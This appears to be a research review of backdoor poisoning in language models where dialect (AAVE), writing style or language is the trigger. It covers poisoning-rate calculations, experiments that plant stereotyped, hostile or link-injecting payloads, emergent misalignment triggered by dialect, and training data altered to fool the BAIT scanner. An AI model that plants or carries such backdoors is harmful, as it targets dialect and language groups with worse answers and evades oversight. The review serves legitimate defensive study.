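Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned AAVE examples to a fine-tuning set of 100,000. If clean AAVE makes up 1% of the set, there are 1,000 AAVE examples with ordinary answers, and the poison is 20% of all the AAVE examples. If clean AAVE makes up 20% of the set, the same poison is only 1.2% of the AAVE examples. In general, if there are *B* poisoned examples in a set of size *N* and clean dialect text makes up a share *s* of the set, the poisoned share of the dialect's examples is:

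$$\pi=\frac{B}{B+sN}$$

| Clean dialect text in the set | Clean dialect examples | Poisoned share of dialect examples, with 250 poisoned | Poisoned examples for a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 71% | 25 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 250 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4.8% | 1,250 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1.2% | 5,000 |

The training loss suggests why this share matters. Imagine that a model recognises the dialect perfectly but cannot tell the poisoned dialect prompts from the clean ones. If it gives the payload a probability *p*, its average loss on dialect prompts is:

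$$-\big[\pi\log p+(1-\pi)\log(1-p)\big]$$

This is lowest when *p* equals π, so a fully trained model would produce the payload for about 20% of dialect messages in one case and 1.2% in the other. If the developer set the model to always choose its most probable response, the payload would not appear in either case. For a string that never occurs in clean text, π is 100% however large the training set is, which fits the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found.

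When the trigger is a dialect, a larger training set would normally contain more clean examples of it, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger model. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if they were as long as the poisoned ones. If 1% of these were in the dialect, the attacker would need about 390,000 poisoned documents to make up 20% of the documents in that dialect. If only 0.13% of the web pages the attacker posted on ended up in the training set, the attacker would have to post on about 300 million pages.

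In the fine-tuning example, poisoned examples would make up 20% of the text in a common dialect only if an attacker added 5,000 of them, nearly 5% of the whole set. That much poison might also damage the model in ways that testers would notice. Halder and colleagues found that perplexity on clean text rose with the poisoning rate, roughly following a power law.

These calculations assume that the model treats all dialect prompts alike. But the poisoned prompts might share a topic, or stylistic patterns from the program that generated them. A model could then learn the payload for that narrower type of prompt, even if the training data also contains plenty of clean dialect text.

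Experiments with words rather than dialects provide some direct evidence that correct examples dilute poisoned ones. Xu and colleagues trained German-to-English systems on about 200,000 sentence pairs, including some that translated "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant". When the set also contained 16 correct translations of the word, the attack needed about twice as many poisoned examples to reach a success rate of around 80%. The researchers suggest that developers could protect a phrase by adding verified translations of it.

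In the same experiments, the attack's success didn't depend only on the share of examples that were poisoned. When Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, the attack became more successful as both numbers rose from 16 to 1,024. A model apparently needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to learn the wrong translation, so 25 in a very scarce dialect might have less effect than 250 in a dialect ten times as common.

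The BadFair experiments provide further evidence that normal examples containing the trigger weaken a backdoor. When Xue and colleagues inserted the trigger into comments about other groups and kept the correct labels, the attack's success rate on the target group fell from 97.6% to 79.5%.

But some clean data may help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples at 600 and found that adding clean examples of the same kind made a model more likely to learn the poisoned trait. Adding general instruction data didn't have this effect. In tests with bird names, clean examples that used modern names for the same birds strengthened the trait more than those that used still-current names from the nineteenth-century naturalist John James Audubon.

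This may be because the modern names gave the model a clearer contrast. If so, ordinary answers to Standard English questions might strengthen a dialect backdoor by showing the model that the dialect is the trigger, while ordinary answers to AAVE questions would weaken it. A developer who wanted to dilute the poisoned data would then need clean text in that dialect.

The existing experiments on style and dialect had little of this protection. Liu and colleagues' original instructions were neutral in tone, so few of them could counteract an emotional trigger. Abbas and colleagues used clean examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, and these examples probably included little AAVE. Both experiments may therefore underestimate how much poisoned data an attacker would need against a model trained on more varied writing.

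It seems likely that language varieties scarce in the training data are easier to attack, but this is an inference from evidence about words and phrases. To test it directly, researchers would have to keep the poisoned AAVE examples fixed and vary the amount of clean AAVE.

Languages with little training data are also vulnerable because developers have few reviewers or software tools to check it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* that attackers could exploit this. They poisoned translations from Malay to Javanese and measured the effect on translations from Indonesian to English, using a word rather than a language as the trigger. With less than 0.01% poisoned data, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time, although the researchers had not touched any Indonesian–English data.

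A reviewer who knows the dialect can find poisoned examples more easily when the dialect is rare in the data. In the example with 1% clean AAVE, there would be 1,250 AAVE examples to read, and one in five would be poisoned. With 20% clean AAVE, there would be 20,250 to read, and only about one in 80 would be poisoned.

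## Writing style and register as triggers

Casual writing can serve as a backdoor's trigger even though two casual messages may share no distinctive word, because a model can learn to respond to many small features together. One message might use "gonna" and leave out capital letters, while another has contractions and no full stop.

### How weak cues add up

Suppose a model has learned six features that are each three times as common in casual messages as in others. If 5% of all messages are casual, a message with one of these features has about a 14% chance of being casual. A message with all six has a 97% chance, provided that the features occur independently. In general, for features *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>n</sub>*:

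$$\frac{P(\text{casual}\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(\text{other}\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}=\frac{P(\text{casual})}{P(\text{other})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(c_i\mid\text{casual})}{P(c_i\mid\text{other})}$$

The starting odds here are 5 to 95 and the product is 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, so the final odds are about 38 to 1. Six real features provide less evidence than this because they overlap. For example, someone who skips capitals will often skip apostrophes too.

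If a filter deleted one of the six features, the chance would fall only to 93%. The filter would also be unlikely to delete any of them, because harmless casual messages contain them all.

The model can learn the backdoor from any combination of features that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, even without a concept of casual writing.

### From sentence structure to machine rewriting

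An early attack of this kind, Hidden Killer (2021), used grammar as its trigger. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), it paraphrased training texts into a rare sentence structure that began with a subordinate clause. The words could differ from one text to the next.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used a writing style as the trigger. Their software rewrote sentences to resemble the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They attacked three small language models that classified film reviews, hate speech and news stories, and reported success rates above 90% in almost all cases. The attacker needed control of the training, because the attack also trained the model to distinguish poisoned texts from clean ones. Qi and colleagues chose the style that the model could most easily distinguish from the original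 text, which favours styles few people use.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also paraphrased each sentence into the trigger style, so the backdoor hardly depended on any shared word or phrase. They tested three styles on five model architectures. Abbas and colleagues cite this attack as a precedent for their use of AAVE.

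These attacks relied on specialised style-transfer software, which could imitate only a few styles. In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), You, Hammoudeh and Lowd instead used GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts in 14 styles, including those of a lawyer and a member of Generation Z. When they poisoned 1% of the data, using the poisoned texts that were hardest for a clean model to classify, the Generation Z style had a 97% success rate on film reviews. On two datasets of abusive language, the rates were 90% and 94%.

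The poisoned examples in this attack had correct labels. If every poisoned film review in the trigger style is positive and correctly labelled, a model may learn to treat the style itself as a sign of a positive review. It then misclassifies negative reviews written in that style. Checking only whether the labels are correct will not reveal the attack.

*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* proposed using the way ChatGPT rewrites a text as the trigger, without naming a style. Later work used narrower triggers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) used single attributes of a style, such as informal language with internet slang. The slang trigger succeeded on 97% of film reviews at a poisoning rate of 5%. Seven students who looked for poisoned texts missed 64% of those with the slang attribute, compared with 22% of those containing a fixed inserted sentence.

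A style works better as a trigger the further it departs from the clean data. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, when the researchers did not select the hardest examples, 1% poisoning gave a success rate of 92% for Biblical style and 26% for tweets. When they asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts without naming a style, the attack was weak on a dataset written by an earlier GPT model, because the poisoned texts were too similar to the clean ones for the model to learn a difference.

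As a defence, You and colleagues added texts in the attacker's style with a different label, four for every five poisoned texts. For the Generation Z style, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 56% on film reviews, and from at least 90% to 31% or less on the three other datasets. The researchers designed these texts to oppose the attack, so text already in the training set might reduce its success less. Still, the result suggests that a register common in the training data would be harder to use as a trigger than Biblical prose.

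### Clean models that fail on odd text

A model may misclassify a Biblical film review even if nobody has poisoned it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argued that researchers had been counting such errors as successful attacks. They trained one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then gave both the same restyled texts. Their corrected measure, the attack success rate difference (ASRD), is the gap between the two:

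$$\mathrm{ASRD}=\left|\mathrm{ASR}(f_p,T_p)-\mathrm{ASR}(f_c,T_p)\right|$$

*f<sub>p</sub>* is the poisoned model, *f<sub>c</sub>* is the clean model, and *T<sub>p</sub>* is the set of texts carrying the trigger. The results below cover four styles and three models for the style attack, and only BERT for the syntactic attack.

| Attack and task | Clean model gives the attacker's label | Poisoned model gives the attacker's label | Difference in points |
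|---|---|---|---|
| Style, hate speech | 88–91% | 90–94% | 0.2–4.6 |
| Style, film reviews | 79–85% | 90–98% | 6–18 |
| Style, news topics | 80–87% | 94–98% | 8–16 |
| Syntax, film reviews | 25% | 98% | 73 |

On the hate-speech dataset, the style attack appeared to succeed about 90% of the time, but Shen and colleagues put the real effect of poisoning at only about 1%. The average over their 12 combinations of style and model is nearer 1.7 points. They concluded that this was not a backdoor attack and left the dataset out of their tests of defences. The syntactic attack did much better on this measure.

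They suggest two reasons why clean models gave the attacker's label so often. Some restyled sentences were unlike the training data, including 21% of the poetic film reviews, according to a detector. In other cases, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so that a negative review had become positive and the attacker's label was correct.

Human readers confirm that older rewriting software sometimes changed the meaning. Five students hired by You et al. agreed with the intended sentiment of 97 of 100 original film reviews, but only 78 of 100 that the software had rewritten in Biblical style. They agreed with 98 of 100 that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the same style. So changed meanings can explain some of the clean models' errors on film reviews, but nowhere near 80%.

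How often clean models misread restyled text also varies between experiments. When You and colleagues poisoned 1% of the film reviews using the older software's Biblical style, the attack succeeded only 19% of the time. If clean models misread such text about 80% of the time in every experiment, the attack should have succeeded at least that often. You and colleagues used a different model, RoBERTa, and altered the rewritten reviews to match the dataset's unusual spacing and lower-case letters. Formatting may have caused some of the errors that Shen and colleagues found, though neither group tested this.

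A dialect backdoor's success rate could also be inflated if the clean model already gives worse answers to AAVE prompts. ASRD corrects for this, but not for poisoning that makes a model worse for everyone, which the excess effect does correct for.

### Informal and legal writing as triggers

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (April 2026) tested six writing styles as triggers: Biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step exposition. People use the last three at work and at home. The researchers attacked seven models with 7 billion parameters or more, including GPT-4.

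In the classification tests, the payload was a wrong category for a news story or an encyclopedia entry. In the text generation tests, it was a sentence directing the reader to a website, added to an otherwise normal answer. A clean model would not be expected to produce that sentence, so clean models' errors can't inflate the success rate as they did in the earlier experiments.

Some of the backdoors were planted through a hidden system prompt. GPT-4 produced the payload for 59.5% of customer-support tickets written in an informal style and 83.5% of those written in a legal style, but never for ordinary tickets. The much smaller Phi-4 produced it for only 29.5% and 35.5%. More capable models are more vulnerable to this method because it depends on the model understanding an instruction about style.

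They planted the others by fine-tuning four open models on general instructions, with 20% of the data poisoned. They tried both standard training and a version with extra loss terms that rewarded the payload on triggered inputs and penalised it elsewhere. They then tested the second set of models on support tickets, which were not in the training data.

| Trigger and model | Success, standard training | Success, additional loss terms | Success on support tickets | False activations on support tickets |
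|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, Mistral | 59% | 85.5% | 92% | 3% |
| Informal, LLaMA-3.1 | 8% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Informal, Phi-4 | 69% | 73% | 81.5% | 9.5% |
| Informal, DeepSeek-14B | 65% | 82.5% | 87% | 2% |
| Legal, Mistral | 58% | 99.5% | 88% | 11% |
| Legal, LLaMA-3.1 | 2% | 63% | 90% | 73.5% |
| Legal, Phi-4 | 64% | 99% | 97.5% | 13% |
| Legal, DeepSeek-14B | 70.5% | 82.5% | 94.5% | 16.5% |

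Only someone who runs the training can add terms to the loss. The standard results are closer to what a dishonest data contributor might achieve, and they range from 2% to 70.5% even though a fifth of the examples were poisoned. Liu and colleagues' emotional trigger succeeded more than 98% of the time with about 1% poisoned data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their success rates differ, but a high success rate for a provider's attack doesn't guarantee a high rate for a contributor's.

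A false activation occurs when the payload appears on an input without the trigger. The legal trigger caused more of these than the informal one in every model, possibly because people already write somewhat formally to a company's support desk. In LLaMA-3.1, the legal backdoor had a success rate of 90% but also affected 73.5% of ordinary tickets. If an untampered model never adds the link, the excess effect is only 16.5 points, compared with 89 points for Mistral's informal backdoor.

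False activations also make the targeting imprecise. If 12% of users wrote in legal style and everyone else wrote ordinary tickets, about one in seven of the people affected by LLaMA-3.1's backdoor would be legal-style writers, only slightly more than if users were chosen at random. The trigger based on ChatGPT's rewriting was even worse in three of the four models, where it affected between 73.5% and 97.5% of ordinary tickets.

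Defences that inspect the input had little success against these styles. The triggered texts were about as predictable as normal writing, and sometimes more so, and a filter that looks for out-of-place words flagged at most 11% of them. BAIT, a scanner that examines the model and tries to reconstruct the payload, found 91% of the backdoored models in 360 trials, which included the six styles and more conventional triggers. After the researchers modified the training data to mislead the scanner, that figure fell to 32% overall and to 20% for the informal and legal triggers.

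The BAIT scanner searches for a fixed sequence of words that the model is unusually likely to produce. The added link was such a sequence, but stereotypes or bad advice worded differently each time would be harder for BAIT to detect.

### People and occasions

Young people use more slang, and people with legal training write more legal prose. But age is hard to infer from writing alone. You and Lowd trained a clean model on 68,000 blog posts to predict which of three age groups the writer belonged to, and it was right only 55% of the time. The model could also use the topic of the post, which a style trigger would ignore.

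Profession may be easier to recognise from specialised prose, but lawyers don't always write in legal prose, and other people sometimes do. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are lawyers and that 40% of their messages contain legal prose. Other users include it in 3% of their messages, perhaps because they are disputing a bill or have pasted in part of a lease. If 1,000 users send one message each, a trigger that detects legal prose perfectly will affect 8 lawyers and about 29 other people.

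If each person's messages are independent, then after ten messages each, the backdoor will have hit all 20 lawyers at least once, along with about 257 other people, and its precision will have dropped from 21% to 7%. Independence is unrealistic for a dialect that someone uses habitually, but more plausible for a register, which changes with the task.

Most of the people affected would still be in a similar situation, dealing with a contract, a dispute or an official document. A lawyer asking for a recipe would get a normal answer, while a tenant who pasted in a lease clause written by the landlord's lawyer would trigger the backdoor and get a bad one. Informal and emotional triggers would similarly affect people when they were in a hurry or upset. The harm could be serious, since people may most need good advice at these times, but it would depend more on a person's situation than on the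 group they belong to.

None of these style experiments measured which people a backdoor would affect. The researchers generally used software to restyle existing reviews, posts, news stories and tickets as test inputs, so nobody knows how often real teenagers or lawyers would trigger the same backdoors. The false-activation rates in the April 2026 experiments are the closest evidence, but they combine all ticket writers and include no data on age, education or occupation.

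## Dialect as a trigger

Two experiments with chatbots have used a dialect as a backdoor trigger. In both, the dialect was African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and an OpenAI model wrote the AAVE text for the training data.

### Stereotyped answers to AAVE prompts

Abbas and colleagues released their paper in July 2025 and a revised version in October. The figures below come from the July version.

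The researchers started with Dolly-15k, a public dataset written by Databricks employees, and added AAVE prompts with replies that expressed one of ten stereotypes of Black Americans, such as criminality or laziness. GPT-4o wrote these examples. The researchers spread them across the ten stereotypes after finding in early tests that favouring some over others made little difference.

One set of runs used about 4,000 training examples, of which 4, 40 or 200 were poisoned. The other added 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples to 15,000 clean ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and reported further results for Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) in an appendix.

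Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored the answers to the AAVE and Standard English versions of each prompt. The table shows the excess effect for each run, in points on the toxicity score. The paper doesn't give an unpoisoned score for the 15,000-example runs, so the calculation uses the unpoisoned score from the smaller dataset for every run.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
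|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 4,000 | 0.7 | −4.4 | −0.3 | 3.8 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 5.9 | −2.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 12.0 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | −0.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 3.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 58.4 | −3.9 | 22.0 | 18.8 |

The attack usually worked with 200 poisoned examples. The excess effect was positive in seven of the eight runs and averaged 17.8 points. In the 16 runs with 100 or fewer poisoned examples, it averaged only 1.6 points. Qwen's scores may understate the harm because the model sometimes answered in Chinese, which Abbas and colleagues say lowered its measured toxicity.

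Some of the poisoning also raised toxicity on Standard English prompts. When Mistral's training data contained 40 poisoned examples, its toxicity score rose by 9.8 points on the AAVE prompts and by 9.1 on the Standard English versions, so the dialect made little difference. The July version describes Standard English inputs as "largely unaffected", while the October abstract describes them more cautiously as "comparatively lower yet not immune".

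### Dose and model size

If the poisoned examples caused the difference between dialects, adding more of them should generally widen it. Llama 1B fits this pattern within each dataset, but Llama 3B's excess effect fell from 11.7 points with 50 poisoned examples to about −4 with 100 or 200.

The two runs with 200 poisoned examples are the most puzzling. The poison made up 5% of the smaller dataset and 1.31% of the larger one. From the higher rate to the lower, the excess effect rose from 12.0 to 58.4 points for Llama 1B but fell from 26.1 to −3.9 points for Llama 3B.

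The extra clean data was probably nearly all in Standard English, so it may have sharpened the contrast between the dialects instead of diluting the poisoned data. That would fit the results for Llama 1B, Qwen and Mistral, but not for Llama 3B, where the effect disappeared.

Llama 3B's unpoisoned score on AAVE prompts, 5.30, also looks odd, because four of its six poisoned versions scored lower. A high baseline makes the excess effect look small, but even if the true baseline had been 1, the excess effect for the 1.31% result would have been only 0.4 points.

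The results in Abbas and colleagues' paper don't support their conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. Llama 3B had a larger excess effect than Llama 1B in only two of the six comparisons, and its average was 4.0 points, compared with 13.4 for Llama 1B. Mistral, the largest of the four models, averaged 7.2. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned a hidden backdoor much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. The October abstract reports effects across several model families and sizes but no longer mentions greater vulnerability in larger models.

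They suggest that the erratic pattern in Llama 3B comes from interactions between the model's size, the length of the context and the way the trigger generalises. A simpler possibility is chance. They report one result for each combination of model and dataset and don't give the number of test prompts, but every percentage of stereotyped answers in the paper's text and tables is an even number, as one would expect if each run had 50 test prompts.

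If the toxicity score is an average out of 100 over the same 50 prompts, one completely toxic answer adds 2 points. Two or three such answers would account for Llama 3B's high baseline, and most of the small effects in the table could be noise. But 50 prompts are enough to show that Llama 1B and 3B behaved differently at the 1.31% rate, where their AAVE scores were 66.1 and 2.43. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether the difference came from model size or from chance variation between training runs.

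### GPT-4o as a judge of stereotypes

GPT-4o also identified which of the ten stereotypes each answer to the AAVE prompts reflected and rated the answer's bias from 1 to 5. Llama 3B at the 5% rate had the highest result, with GPT-4o finding stereotypes in 72% of the answers and giving an average rating of 3.6.

The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. When Qwen was trained with four poisoned examples, GPT-4o labeled 34% of its answers as stereotyped, compared with 42% when it was trained with 200. Four examples in 4,000 seem unlikely to have caused a third of the answers to be stereotyped. Perhaps Qwen already gave such answers, or GPT-4o labeled answers as stereotyped too readily. The paper lists no stereotype rate for the unpoisoned Qwen and Mistral models, and no rates for Standard English prompts, so we can't calculate an excess effect for stereotypes.

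The variation between runs may not mean much either. With 50 prompts per run, two models that both stereotype 40% of the time would differ by 10 points or more by chance in about a third of comparisons. Across all six runs, Qwen's rates ranged from 32% to 42%, and Mistral's from 34% to 50%.

GPT-4o saw the AAVE prompt along with the answer and was asked how biased the answer was "toward Black individuals", so the dialect of the prompt could have influenced the rating. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos) tested five language models as judges of toxicity across 60 language varieties and found their judgements sensitive to dialect. A fairer test would have hidden the prompts from GPT-4o and mixed in answers to the Standard English versions.

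The stereotype "unintelligent or lazy" was among the two most common in 21 of the 24 runs, even though the researchers had spread the poisoned examples across all ten stereotypes. The models may have drawn on associations from pretraining, or GPT-4o may have favoured that label.

The poisoned prompts may not have needed to be in AAVE. A model that already associates the dialect with Black Americans might give AAVE users more stereotyped answers after learning the same stereotypes from Standard English prompts. Abbas and colleagues don't report training a model this way. If doing so produced similar results, the attack would be strengthening an existing bias instead of creating a dialect trigger, and any text full of racial stereotypes might have the same effect.

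The poisoned models also lost some of their general safeguards. The clean Llama models refused every prompt designed to elicit racist output, while the poisoned ones complied, often at the first attempt, and used slurs that did not appear in the poisoned data. Abbas and colleagues describe AAVE as an implicit trigger for this behaviour, but they do not compare these prompts in the two dialects or report rates. Their results are therefore better evidence that the models' safeguards weakened in general than that dialect triggered the racist output.

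### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained to give bad medical advice, for instance, may also give harmful answers to questions about money or marriage. The slurs in the AAVE experiment may be a related effect, since the models went beyond what the poisoned examples contained.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) examined Llama and Qwen models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to go with a particular idea or manner. Some were stronger in emergently misaligned models. Training on bad advice may therefore strengthen a general "character" that the model can adopt on many subjects. If a model learned to adopt that character only for certain users, a small amount of narrow training could give those users worse answers about almost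 anything.

*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether dialect can control the effect. The researcher wrote open-ended questions in Standard English, had GPT-5.1 convert them to AAVE, and collected ten answers to each version. GPT-4o scored how well the answers matched human values, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned.

The original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored almost the same in Standard English and AAVE. The researcher then tested a version that others had trained on bad medical advice in Standard English. This model behaved better when the user wrote in AAVE on most questions, with exceptions including those nicknamed "ruler" and "husband". It did badly in both dialects on a question that invited medical advice.

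Nobody had planned that difference, and the results are compatible with two explanations. The AAVE questions may have been less like the training data, so that less of the bad behaviour carried over. Or models may learn different personas for users from different backgrounds, which is the explanation the researcher prefers.

For the last experiment, the researcher built a dataset of about 7,000 medical questions. Half were in AAVE with bad answers, and half were in Standard English with good ones. The trained model scored lower on the AAVE version of every test question, including those outside medicine. Dialect had become a trigger for emergent misalignment, though an imperfect one, because the model also gave misaligned answers to the Standard English versions of three questions.

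In one respect, this is better evidence for a dialect trigger than the larger study by Abbas and colleagues. The payload was bad medical advice, which has no obvious connection with Black Americans, so existing racial stereotypes are less likely to explain the gap. The original model also treated the two dialects alike, so the gap after training is close to the excess effect.

The experiment made the backdoor as easy as possible to learn, though. The poisoning rate was 50%, and every AAVE example in the training set was poisoned. Only someone who controls the whole training set could arrange this. The experiment also tested only one model on a small set of questions, and the post charts the scores without statistical tests.

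Training a second model to give bad answers in Standard English and good answers in AAVE would have helped show whether it mattered which dialect was the trigger. An equally large gap in the other direction would probably mean that the model was using dialect as an arbitrary signal. A smaller gap would suggest that it was easier to make the model mistreat AAVE speakers than Standard English speakers.

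### AAVE written by chatbots

Neither experiment reports testing its backdoor on AAVE written by people who speak it. This matters because there is good evidence that chatbots often don't write the dialect as its speakers do.

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared three models' imitations of AAVE with interviews of native speakers and with tweets that probably contained AAVE. They counted how many sentences used each of seven grammatical features. The results for GPT-4o-mini are especially relevant because the LessWrong researcher used that model to convert the training questions.

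| Feature, per 10,000 sentences | Human tweets | GPT-4o-mini tweets | Human interviews | GPT-4o-mini interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 88 | 30 | 11 |
| "Ain't" | 242 | 116 | 85 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negation | 250 | 205 | 515 | 23 |

The model used the habitual "be" twice as often as people did in tweets, but less than half as often in interviews, where it almost never used "ain't". Gemma and Llama showed different patterns, and in tweets Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did. A backdoor trained on AAVE generated by one chatbot could therefore depend on a mixture of features that few speakers produce.

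Dunlap and McCoy also found that the invented interviews often featured single-parent homes, poverty and neighbourhood violence, with basketball or the army as a way out. If a chatbot writes poisoned prompts with similar themes, a model trained on them may learn to respond to the themes as well as the grammar. An AAVE speaker asking about a tax form would then be less likely to trigger the backdoor. Converting existing questions, as in the LessWrong experiment, is less likely to introduce such themes than asking a chatbot to invent prompts.

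The imitations may be poor partly because models drift back towards the standard dialect. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters systematically preferred Standard English continuations even after a passage in AAVE.

Chatbots can write AAVE better when they are given examples. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral two to five real examples of AAVE, then asked them to continue texts that people had begun. A group of 228 Black American annotators judged the results about as authentic as transcribed human speech and did not find them mocking or offensive.

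These findings can both be true because a reader judges whether someone could plausibly have written a sentence, while Dunlap and McCoy counted how often features appeared across thousands of sentences. A text can sound authentic even if it uses the habitual "be" too often. Real examples probably also helped make the text convincing, and neither backdoor experiment's write-up mentions giving the chatbot any. An attacker who provided them might plant a trigger that works better on real speakers.

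### Real speakers and other casual writers

AAVE speakers also use the dialect's best-known markers less often than one might expect from test prompts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever took 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews in which AAVE speakers talked to African American interviewers they knew well. A linguist checked each excerpt for five grammatical features, including the habitual "be", a missing "is" and multiple negation. Thirty-seven of the excerpts had none of the five features.

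The linguist found 106 instances across the 500 turns, counting each feature at most once per turn, so at least 79% of turns had none. If a chatbot message resembles one turn, a backdoor triggered by these features would activate on at most 21% of messages, even from people using AAVE at the time. Over five messages, it would activate at least once for about 63% of users. These figures could be higher if the backdoor also responded to spelling and vocabulary, particularly in typed messages, where people can spell words as they say them.

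With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected on average at least 98% of the features that did occur. Without reasoning, only 49% to 57% of its detections were correct. De Timmerman and colleagues asked models that had not been trained for the task to name grammatical features. Responding to a trigger learned in training is a different task, but the errors show that a model can detect AAVE where there is none.

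Human-written AAVE can also affect a model more than an imitation does. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 Standard English problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The tested models' average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the original problems to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. Performance fell less when the researchers inserted AAVE features into the original problems automatically. They attribute part of the difference to conversational habits that simple grammatical rules don't capture.

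A backdoor would not necessarily work better on real speakers. The model might have learned to recognise the chatbot's version of AAVE, in which case many real messages would not trigger the backdoor. Or it might respond to anything that departs from Standard English, in which case real AAVE would trigger it, but so would messages from speakers of other dialects, learners of English and people typing in a hurry.

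The backdoor in the LessWrong post could plausibly have responded just as strongly to any informal message as to AAVE. In the example the post prints, the "AAVE" user writes "ASAP", "somethin'", "wanna" and "a whole lotta effort", none of which is specific to AAVE. Only the question "how I make a quick buck?", which leaves out "do", is closer to the dialect's grammar. The researcher didn't test informal Standard English. A trigger that responded to any informal message would have far lower precision than one that recognised AAVE.

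The October version by Abbas and colleagues adds a Southern dialect as a second trigger and reports that the effects were most consistent for AAVE. Southern English shares some grammatical features with AAVE, including multiple modals such as "might can", so it would also make a good near-trigger. Researchers could poison a model using only AAVE as the trigger and measure how often Southern prompts activate the payload.

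Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment in 2026 with a different dialect. Related work has moved to other features that users supply unknowingly. *Poison with Style* describes a backdoor, triggered by a developer's own coding style, that makes coding assistants produce insecure code.

The voice experiments by Krčo and colleagues come closest to the missing test of synthetic training data. In their main setting, they trained on two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech for each target speaker, then tested only on real recordings from other sessions. With the actress Judi Dench as the target, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of her clips in one speech model and 97.0% in another, and other speakers triggered it at most 1.7% of the time. Mostly synthetic training data can therefore produce a trigger that works on real speech, at least when the imitation is close and the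 attacker adds some real examples. A similar test for dialects could use the 1,216 problems rewritten by AAVE speakers as matched pairs.

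## Language as a trigger

A model can usually recognise a language more reliably than a dialect. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes backdoors that need two trigger words, one in the instruction and one in the text it applies to. In a closing note on ethics, the researchers suggest that an attacker could choose the victims by replacing the first word with a language. In a translation system, the backdoor would then harm only people who used that language and also wrote the second word. The researchers didn't test this idea, and all their datasets were in English.

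### Poisoning one task

Wang and colleagues tested language as a trigger in *BadLingual* (2025). Their simplest attack started with an English training set for a single task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. They used translation software to translate a random 5% of the questions into the trigger language, then replaced the answers with either a sentence claiming that speakers of the language are less intelligent or option A for every question.

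The attack worked well on the task it was built for. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the everyday-knowledge questions in CommonsenseQA, gave a hostile answer to 98.8% of the questions in German. With French and Italian as triggers, the rates were 96.6% and 94.8%. The model with the German backdoor got 70.2% of the English questions right, compared with 69.9% for a model trained on clean data. A different hostile sentence, a refusal to serve speakers of the language, worked about as well.

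The wrong-answer payload is less harmful than its success rates make it seem. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that always chose A would be right about a fifth of the time.

Not every combination succeeded. GLM-4-9B gave the hostile answer to only 25.5% of the Italian questions in a school science set. But when Wang and colleagues attacked models that classified film reviews and news stories, all seven trigger languages they tried, including Arabic, Japanese and Korean, worked at least 96% of the time.

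The attacker had a large advantage because the poisoned questions were the only German ones in the training set. They made up 5% of CommonsenseQA's roughly 9,740 training questions, or fewer than 500. A developer's multilingual training data would normally also contain German questions with ordinary answers, which would counteract the backdoor.

The German was machine-translated in both training and testing, as the AAVE was in the LessWrong experiment. Machine translation is less of a problem when the trigger is a whole language rather than a dialect, because even awkward German is much closer to a native speaker's German than to English.

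### Spreading to other tasks

People ask chatbots about many subjects, so a backdoor that works on only one kind of question will miss most of the target group's messages. Wang and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama on the poisoned CommonsenseQA data, then tested it on five other sets of questions in the trigger language. The table shows how often the model produced the payload.

| Test questions | French | German | Italian |
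|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (same task as training) | 96.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
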